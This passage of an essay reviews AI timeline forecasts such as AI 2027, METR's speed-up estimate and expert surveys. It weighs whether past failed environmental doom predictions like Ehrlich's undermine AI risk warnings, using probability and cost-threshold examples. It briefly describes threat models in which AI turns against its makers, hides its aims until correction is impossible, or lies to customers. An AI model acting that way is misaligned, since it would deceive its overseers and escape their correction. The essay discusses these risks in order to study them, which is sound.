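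"Most likely" meant that 2027 was the most probable year, which statisticians call the mode. The median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of the event having happened, can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never. The mode is 2027, but the chances through 2029 total only 47%, so the median is in 2030. The same person can honestly write a story set in 2027 and tell a journalist that their median is around 2030.

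The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI over the years. Some of the early dates are rough guesses based on other statements they made at the time.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
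| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When Kokotajlo and Lifland published *AI 2027*, neither thought AGI more likely than not by the end of that year. They said so at the time, but a title gets more attention than a discussion of uncertainty. When they moved their forecasts later in late 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode, the single most likely year, with a newer median or model result. Kokotajlo's forecast had still moved by more than two years and Lifland's by about four.

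Kokotajlo gave his reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview in 2025. He said AI companies could not keep multiplying their spending on computing power for much longer, which would slow progress. AI might also start to speed up its own development, but a study had made him doubt that this was already happening. He thought the slowdown and the speed-up were about equally likely to come first, and put his median at about 2029.

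### How the authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means on pace, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in about October, after six months, so by this simple measure it grew at a third of the predicted pace.

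The results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them as personal assistants.

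Averaged by category, progress came out at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, and in February 2026 they settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, with a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse measure. By July they had more data and raised the estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, put it at 70 to 90%.

Dividing the scenario's timings by such a figure gives revised dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) between about 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the later range was too early, because they expected growth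 in computing power to slow down, and moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of all of them and chose the less flattering average. A bigger limitation is that 2025 was the least controversial part of the scenario. Somebody who expected AI to improve steadily for decades and never threaten anyone could have made many of the same predictions for that year. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore evidence about the speed of progress, but very little evidence about whether AI will turn against its makers, as it does in the scenario in 2027. Similarly, a good match with World3's projections for the years before its collapse is little evidence that the collapse will follow.

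### The update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts back to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

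Several things changed their minds, and the most important was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. (Taking 80% of a doubling as 2^0.8 gives 1.74.) In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later, so by this measure the real world was ahead of the scenario.

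They then tried several ways of extending the trend. Most of the simple ones put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their more elaborate model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figure, gave February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Some start from the same report, and others depend on what Anthropic's staff say about how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

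The forecasters had also been badly surprised. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and they could not confidently explain why the model was wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about their new forecast, although in this case the model had underestimated the speed-up.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts later and then earlier within two years, giving his reasons each time. This differs from the successive last chances to save the climate, whose dates were always moved later. But a reader who treats any one of his forecasts as settled will probably have to revise it within months.

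In the update, the authors called it "incredibly urgent" to pause work on the most advanced AI, or at least to slow it considerably, if they are right that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027. They argued that companies are not on track to make such a system safe before using it to build its successors. They gave no date for a catastrophe, and a successful pause would prevent anyone from finding out whether their 2027 forecast was right.

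### Other forecasters

Most other people who forecast AI's abilities have recently underestimated them too. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most.

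| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
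| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

The first two forecasts were higher than most people's. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers about problems like the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

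Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts he looked at, but its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's comparison covers a short period in which progress was unusually fast. The record for 2025 alone is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters overshot on that year's benchmarks, though not by enough to change their views much as a group. For example, they had expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the best model got 81%. Test scores also measure something much narrower than the ability to do a job. Todd and most other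 forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

People who have seen the same evidence still disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

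An outside panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expected an even longer wait. The institute asked when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The forecasts were published in June 2026, but the panel answered in April and May, before that year's most striking results in mathematics. The panel has also been too cautious about several of the tests Todd looked at. Both are reasons to expect an earlier date, though not necessarily one as early as 2027.

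### The early promises

For most of the field's history, AI forecasters expected far too much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

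Simon and Minsky were promising something they wanted to build, so their failed predictions were not false alarms. The failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who says human-level AI is close, whether that person welcomes it or fears it. But they are not evidence of what such an AI would do, because neither man forecast that.

Some people who now warn about AI have made the same kind of mistake. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. The United States has more radiologists now than it did then. In 2001 Yudkowsky, who was then hoping to build an AI able to improve itself explosively, guessed that one would appear between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

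### Catastrophe dates that have passed

In early 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, tested the accusation that AI risk advocates had cried wolf by looking for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since turned out false. She began with five commentators who had made the accusation, but none of them cited such a prediction. She then asked for examples on Twitter, and nobody sent one that met her standard.

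The replies did include some cases she thought embarrassing. In 2023 a nonprofit called the Future Society proposed strict rules for AI models above a certain size, arguing that they could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. Companies had already released models above that size without harm. She counted this as a mistake, although the nonprofit was proposing regulation, not predicting that the models would kill people. She was also told that a protest group, StopAI, had called for the deletion of all models above the same size because any of them might cause human extinction, and had later removed the demand from its website. She could not confirm this, but called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf. Others mentioned GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction.

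Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged the weaknesses of her search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her question, and most of her followers shared her worries about AI. Her standard was also strict. It excluded Hinton, who in 2023 expected AI smarter than humans within five to 20 years and so cannot be shown wrong before 2043, and Yudkowsky, who has usually refused to give dates. She agreed that people are entitled to be suspicious of a disaster that someone can always postpone. She also accepted that it will be fair to say people like her cried wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity has not appeared within ten years at most.

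At least two older predictions come close to what she was looking for. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He thought this might mean extinction, but also that it might go well. The thirty years ended in 2023 without the prediction coming true, but elsewhere in the essay Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, which is still a few years away.

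The other prediction is Yudkowsky's, and it is about nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) rather than AI. As the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022, Yudkowsky argued in 1999, when he was about 20, that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. A critic can fairly hold this against his judgement, just as Ehrlich's failed famine predictions count against Ehrlich's later warnings, but it does not count against Hinton or Bengio, who reached their views separately.

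No well-known AI risk advocate seems to have flatly predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has passed since Hastings-Woodhouse's search. Yudkowsky may have come closest in February 2024, when he told the *Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two years or ten. The two years ended in February 2026, but his main guess runs to 2029. Hardly anyone has searched systematically, though, and posts by less famous people probably include some worse examples.

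### Dates due by 2030

Two AI risk advocates have bet money that AI will end the world. In such a bet the optimist has to pay first, because the pessimist could not collect after the world ended. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even on average if the chance of doom by then is one half, although he joked that he was trying to put Caplan's record of winning bets to good use. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet of 10,000 euros, which Colbourn loses if humanity survives 2027. Colbourn has offered to bet up to $250,000 to show how serious he is.

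The important prediction with the earliest date is Anthropic's. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this forecast to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027", and thought that AI might be speeding up the engineering part of AI research about twofold by early 2027. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress had already doubled by November 2026, AI research has sped up more than Redwood expected, and Anthropic's forecast looks less unlikely than it did.

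| Due | Statement | Kind of date | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Ability | None ("we expect") |
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | Ability | "Likely" |
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Ability | 35–65% |
| End of 2027 | Colbourn's bet: AI kills everyone | Catastrophe | None |
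| About autumn 2028 | Yudkowsky: children conceived in 2022 reach kindergarten | Catastrophe | "Fair chance" that they do |
| End of 2028 | Erdil: AI improves itself past every human expert | Ability | About 20% |
| End of 2029 | Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan: AI ends the world | Catastrophe | About 50%, if the odds are taken seriously |
| End of 2029 or 2030 | Coxon: AI kills everyone | Catastrophe | None ("could") |
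| 2030 | Kokotajlo in 2020: point of no return | Action | About 50% |
| 2030 | Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | Ability | None |
| 2030 | *AI 2027*: AI kills almost everyone in one of two endings | Catastrophe | None |

The two forecasts of AI ability for the end of 2027 will be especially informative because they fall due soon and the forecasters defined what they were predicting. People may still dispute the result. Redwood Research warned that a company might not release its most capable AI for some time, which would delay any judgment based on public evidence. The point of no return will be even harder to judge, since it could pass without anyone noticing.

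## How much the environmental failures count against warnings about AI

Most of the dates given for an AI catastrophe have not yet passed, so critics looking for failed warnings often cite ones from the 1970s. Those failures justify trusting people who warn of disaster somewhat less, but they are weak evidence that AI is safe, because Ehrlich's mistakes were about wheat and birth rates. Knowing why he was wrong is more useful than knowing that he was, and some of the reasons make the AI warnings look more plausible.

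### Who makes the comparison

In 2023 Pessimists Archive quoted Ehrlich's 1970 prediction, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", and told readers they could be forgiven for thinking it was Yudkowsky's. It called both men fearmongers with too much at stake to question their own views, and promised that Yudkowsky would turn out to be just as wrong.

The article also made an argument about AI itself, whose strength doesn't depend on whether Ehrlich was right. Yudkowsky had compared fighting a superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. The article replied that chess has fixed rules and a computer can practise it against itself millions of times, which it cannot do with the real world. A reader answered that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but not why they could never master anything messier.

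James A. Lewis wrote *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He called the fear of AI the newest of many panics, all of them mistaken except the fear of nuclear war. He recommended Paul Sabin's *The Bet* as an account of misplaced fears, although Sabin declared no winner and thought environmental warnings had helped to clean the air. Lewis also cited a pundit's warning in 2019 that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. He counted it as wrong because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years, but that figure includes only officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis allowed.

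More comparisons followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an Issues & Insights editorial, began with quotations from Coxon, Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich. It also quoted President Carter's 1977 statement that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, but left out his condition that demand keep rising by 5% a year. On the same day, Worrall's *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (2026), on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, objected that hacking a weak computer system is a long way from global doomsday, which is also an argument about AI.

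In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compared World3 with forecasts like *AI 2027*. He wrote that World3 had added charts and numbers to Ehrlich's rough calculations, and that the newer forecasts likewise use computation to make an old kind of prophecy seem objective. World3 grew out of Jay Forrester's work, not Ehrlich's, but Recht is right that a model can make a guess look like a measurement, as World3 did with the effect of pollution on life expectancy.

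### Scott Alexander's reply

The best-known reply is Scott Alexander's "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone on Twitter had argued that people once wrongly feared coffee, so AI would be fine too. Alexander compared this to arguing that AI is a fish because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

He pointed out that for every needless panic, one can name a danger that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol or OxyContin. Anyone who wants to use the panics as a rule of thumb would have to show that they outnumber the ignored dangers, and nobody has counted. He also explained why examples prove so little when someone has gone looking for them. If two armies differ in a hundred ways, each will be better at something, so a person who wants Russia to win can always mention its good tanks.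 Similarly, the CEI could have filled its list of failed predictions whether most environmental predictions fail or only a few do.

Alexander noticed that his own side does this too. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts sometimes call possible things impossible, which was already well known.

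He went too far in saying that such examples prove "literally nothing". Ehrlich was a prominent scientist who was certain and badly wrong. Anyone who had assumed that prominent scientists do not make such mistakes should now trust them less, by an amount that can be roughly estimated.

### What a loss of trust is worth

If 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, each has a 5% chance of being real before anyone gives a warning. A reliable warner might warn of 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the others. An unreliable warner might warn of 90% of both, so their warnings wouldn't help distinguish the real dangers from the rest.

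Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, and you think a warner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Either kind would warn about 45 of the 50 real dangers. The reliable kind would also give false warnings in 95 of the 950 harmless cases, and the unreliable kind in 855, for an average of 475. On average, then, 45 out of 520 warnings would be correct, so hearing one raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 9%.

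Now a critic reminds you of Ehrlich, and your confidence that the warner is reliable falls from 50% to 33%. The average number of false alarms rises to about 602, so 45 of 647 warnings, or 7%, are correct. The reminder has lowered the chance of danger by less than two percentage points. Even if you lost all confidence in the warner, the chance of danger would only return to the 5% you started with.

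Your trust would fall further, from 50% to 10%, if you learned that the warner had personally raised one false alarm, because an unreliable warner is nine times as likely as a reliable one to do so. Ehrlich's record in the 1970s was therefore a good reason to discount what he said in 2023, but a much weaker reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI.

Direct evidence is different because anyone can check it without trusting the person giving the warning. Statisticians measure its strength by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers run an experiment on AI systems, and the result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. That result multiplies the odds of danger by four, whatever you think of the people giving the warning.

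| Trust that the warner is reliable | Chance of danger after the warning | After the warning and the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 65% |
| 50% | 9% | 27% |
| 33% | 7% | 23% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 19% |
| 0% | 5% | 17% |

The chance could fall below 5% only if people warned more often about harmless things than about dangerous ones. That is hard to believe, because many real disasters, including the COVID-19 pandemic, came after years of warnings. One of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten did suggest something similar, arguing that big events usually come as a surprise, so a prediction of AI doom should make people less worried.

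The numbers are invented, and the real dispute is partly about the direct evidence. Linch (2026) argues in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* that companies are building systems meant to outdo people at almost every task of economic or military importance. Their engineers train these systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can only try to shape a system's goals and hope that the shaping holds. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left three questions open in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Ehrlich's record does not help answer any of them.

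Some critics of AI warnings challenge the evidence without mentioning Ehrlich. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that one would expect a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be filled with evidence, and Neil Chilson wrote in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* that it offers a chain of thought experiments instead. If they are right, the book's arguments have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. That would matter much more than anything Ehrlich said.

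### Which past cases to count

The example assumed a starting figure of 5%, which a critic can reasonably question. Perhaps the record of failed predictions should lower it. In Rode and Fischbeck's collection, all 48 expired predictions of climate catastrophe had failed. A common rule of thumb adds one success and one failure to the record before calculating the rate, which gives the next such prediction a 1 in 50, or 2%, chance of coming true. Starting from 2%, the same half-trusted warning raises the chance of danger to only 3.5%, compared with 9% before. The choice of past cases therefore matters more than the warner's reputation. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class, and there are several to choose from.

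The broadest class is all predictions that technology will destroy civilization. Ben Landau-Taylor defends using this class in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He starts with the years after the First World War, when many people expected new weapons to end civilization, and goes on to fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and AI. In his account, serious thinkers describe something that would be fatal in an extreme form. Then they or their popularizers go from saying it is possible to saying it will happen soon, without good grounds, and after 20 or 30 years people lose interest.

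Landau-Taylor is right that this happens, and he grants that each prediction needs judging on its merits, but it is not obvious which of his cases were failures. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. War came within seven years, bombers burned dozens of cities, and tens of millions of people died. Landau-Taylor counts the prediction as wrong because civilization survived, though anybody who had prepared for a terrible war would have been right to. He also says that industry proved perfectly able to solve its pollution problem, though he notes that most wealthy countries required it to. Some of those warnings were at least partly heeded, so it would be odd to count them against the people who gave them.

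A narrower class contains only forecasts by the same people. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* claims in its title that those warning about AI also warned about the climate. This is mostly untrue of the best-known advocates, since Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky did not make their names by warning about the climate. A columnist in The Spectator wrote that a new cast of Jeremiahs had appeared just as the market for climate alarm collapsed, but that describes a change of fashion. Some critics of climate alarm also take the danger from AI seriously. Andrew Doyle thinks it is all too easy to dismiss the AI researchers as one more set of doom-mongers, and The Spectator ran a piece headlined *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026).

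Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology belongs in this class, but as Shariatmadari (2025) put it in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, one can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". It also helps to examine the reasoning behind a failed prediction. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu recalls that when he checked the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, their reasoning was generally as bad as their results. He has since checked the predictions of Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic.

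The third possibility is to count only warnings with the same causal structure. Ehrlich argued that growing demand would run into a limited supply. AI risk advocates argue that people are making something they may be unable to control, so Ehrlich's failure is not a close precedent. It is less clear what a close precedent would be. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *This time is always different*, puts AI among the many huge changes of the last few centuries. He says that each was unprecedented in some way, and that regions that blocked such changes usually did badly. Hinton instead asks how often a less intelligent thing has controlled a more intelligent one, and he can think of very few examples.

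These two classes support opposite conclusions, and neither is obviously wrong. Hanson's version is also less reassuring than it sounds, because he regards AIs as humanity's descendants and thinks people should expect them "to win conflicts with us", though not to kill their ancestors.

Any class that includes predictions of extinction also has the problem, noted by Rode and Fischbeck, that nobody survives to record a correct one. Even if such predictions usually came true, anyone alive to check them would find that they had all failed. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against the human race surviving the century. Ronald Bailey listed this as a failed prophecy in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, but Russell had left a 25% chance of survival. Survival was four times as likely if there was no danger as it was on Russell's odds, so it is evidence against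 his estimate but doesn't refute it.

Survival is still some evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed any other outcome, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how far to discount this kind of evidence. The problem does not excuse Ehrlich, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted and seen that he was right.

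### Curves that stop

The clearest likeness between the two sets of warnings is that both rely on extending a curve. In an article that Popular Science revisited in October, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalled the most extreme case. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

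population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. That date is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, so he was not being entirely serious. But the formula worked very well for a time.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
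| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For forty years the forecast was never wrong by more than about an eighth, although the growth rate had begun to fall within a few years of its publication. Within another decade it was too inaccurate to be useful.

This growth is faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. Some forecasts of AI have the same shape, because if AI speeds up AI research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Such growth also has to slow eventually, and forecasters can easily miss what will slow it, as von Foerster missed the preference for smaller families. Companies might run out of money, chips or electricity, or have to wait for experiments that nobody can hurry.

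However, Ehrlich's argument depended on his curve continuing until it hit a limit, while warnings about AI depend on theirs continuing only until AI is better than people at the tasks that matter. The danger remains even if the curve levels off after that. AI has also exceeded most forecasts on several measures since early 2025. The table shows that a good fit is little reason to trust a trend, but it would be strange to say that forecasts that were too low repeat Ehrlich's mistake.

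### Prices, inventors and time

The inventors and farmers whom Ehrlich underestimated could make money by growing more grain, which made famine less likely. AI companies, by contrast, compete to build the more capable systems that the advocates fear, because customers will pay a great deal for them.

Recht makes a similar point when he calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He means it as a criticism, because the scenarios largely repeat what the companies say they want to build. But if rich companies are spending trillions of dollars to make the first half of a forecast come true, that half deserves more confidence than the famine predictions of 1968, which nobody was trying to fulfil. This reasoning doesn't apply to the second half, in which the AI turns on people, because the companies are not trying to bring that about.

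Inventors may solve that problem too. A company whose AI lies to customers or deletes their files has a reason to fix these faults, because it will lose business. Bailey quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on learning from less powerful systems to avoid having only one chance to get it right. Trial and error has worked for most technologies, including the new wheat. But it requires people to notice an error and survive it, and people who warn about AI worry that a system could hide its aims until correction is impossible. The market also fails here, as it does with carbon dioxide, because a company does not pay for the risk it imposes on everybody else.

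Solutions also take time. The breeding programme that did most to prove Ehrlich wrong began in Mexico more than twenty years before he wrote. In "The Last Americans" (Diamond, 2003), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that a major new technology takes five to thirty years to develop and put to use, if it catches on at all. He was answering people who thought environmentalists had been wrong before and would be wrong again. His list of environmental problems has a mixed record, but the delay he described matters more if a danger may arrive within a few years. If superhuman AI arrives in 2028, then by his estimate the methods for controlling it should already be well advanced.

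The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to expect more time. People can take decades to adopt a new AI method where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that tried one company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like that make hospitals cautious. This is a good argument against AI suddenly taking over medicine, and Hinton ignored it when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists. The argument is weaker for AI research, because AI companies can use a new system themselves as soon as it is ready.

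### Who is warning, and what they gain

Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies. Plenty of scientists shared his fear, but many economists who studied food and resources did not. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI, so their expertise is much closer to the subject of their warnings. Their expertise does not cover everything the warnings depend on, such as how governments would respond.

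AI researchers are divided. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Landau-Taylor objects that we can't learn when superhuman AI will arrive by collecting such guesses, and one could object to the extinction figure in the same way. The survey does show that the worry is common among AI researchers, but they agree on it far less than climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet.

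Agreement is also weaker evidence if people have copied one another. In the earlier example, two independent warnings from people you half trust would raise the chance of danger from 5% to about 15%. If the second person was only repeating the first one's book, the chance would stay close to 9%.

Some critics think the warnings are a way to make money. Strom (2026) wrote in *We Are Always Doomed Because Scared People Demand to Be Saved* that "doom is good for business." He argued that doomsayers always put the end a few years away, because people ignore a distant date and a very near one soon exposes the fraud. One of Alexander's readers made the more careful claim that most threats do not come true when the person describing them gains from being believed. This fits the probability example well, since warnings are unreliable when they come from someone with a reason to warn about everything.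 Ehrlich gained fame and sold two million books, though he seems to have believed what he wrote.

The incentives in AI are more mixed. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes companies' products seem more powerful. That is a good reason to be wary when a company says its own product might end the world. Advocacy groups also raise money from frightened donors. But Hinton and Coxon left well-paid jobs before they spoke freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to promise OpenAI that he would not criticize it. Far more money also depends on nobody slowing AI down than on warnings about it.

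### The cost of listening

People who act only on warnings that are probably true will ignore some that they should act on. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss, *p*, is high enough that *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. In other words:

*p* > *C*/*L*

The threshold was 20% for the road manager who could spend $1,000 on salt to avoid a $5,000 loss. If the loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. Someone who warns at exactly that threshold can still give good advice, even though 49 of every 50 warnings will be false alarms.

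This defence works only for people who admit that the disaster they warn of will probably not happen. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote in November 2026 that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would leave his readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Even if that estimate is exactly right, there is an 80% chance that critics will be able to quote his warning as a false alarm in November 2027. Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions of people would starve no matter what anyone did, so the defence does not work for him.

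The threshold rises if the precaution may not work. Suppose slowing AI down would do 4% as much harm as a catastrophe and would prevent half of catastrophes. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 8%. In the earlier example, being reminded of Ehrlich lowered the estimated chance from 9% to 7%, which would change the decision. If slowing down did only 1% as much harm as a catastrophe, the threshold would be 2% and the reminder would make no difference. If it did 10% as much harm, the threshold would be 20% and slowing down would not be worthwhile either way. Most people who disagree about AI differ much more over the risk and the harm of slowing down than over how much Ehrlich's record matters.

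Ehrlich's example is most useful for thinking about the harm that remedies can do. He told his readers that they would be better off even if he was wrong, but left out what his remedies would do to the people who had to undergo them. Pessimists Archive blames his ideas for forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. This exaggerates his influence in India, and the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who in 1978 came across European population models in the spirit of *The Limits to Growth*. But her account supports the broader point that officials can do great harm when they act on a confident forecast.

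Most AI risk advocates ask for much less, such as testing, regulation or a pause in building the most powerful systems. These measures would fall first on companies rather than poor families, but a pause would also delay new drugs, and some people who might have lived would die. Yudkowsky wants governments to track advanced chips and to be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, which could start a war. Hanson says that a worldwide pause would require frighteningly large powers, and that authorities who block a change hardly ever decide later that it has become safe. A government can at least lift a pause if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas many of the people sterilized in India could never have children again.

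## How AI risk advocates can state dates, and what each way costs

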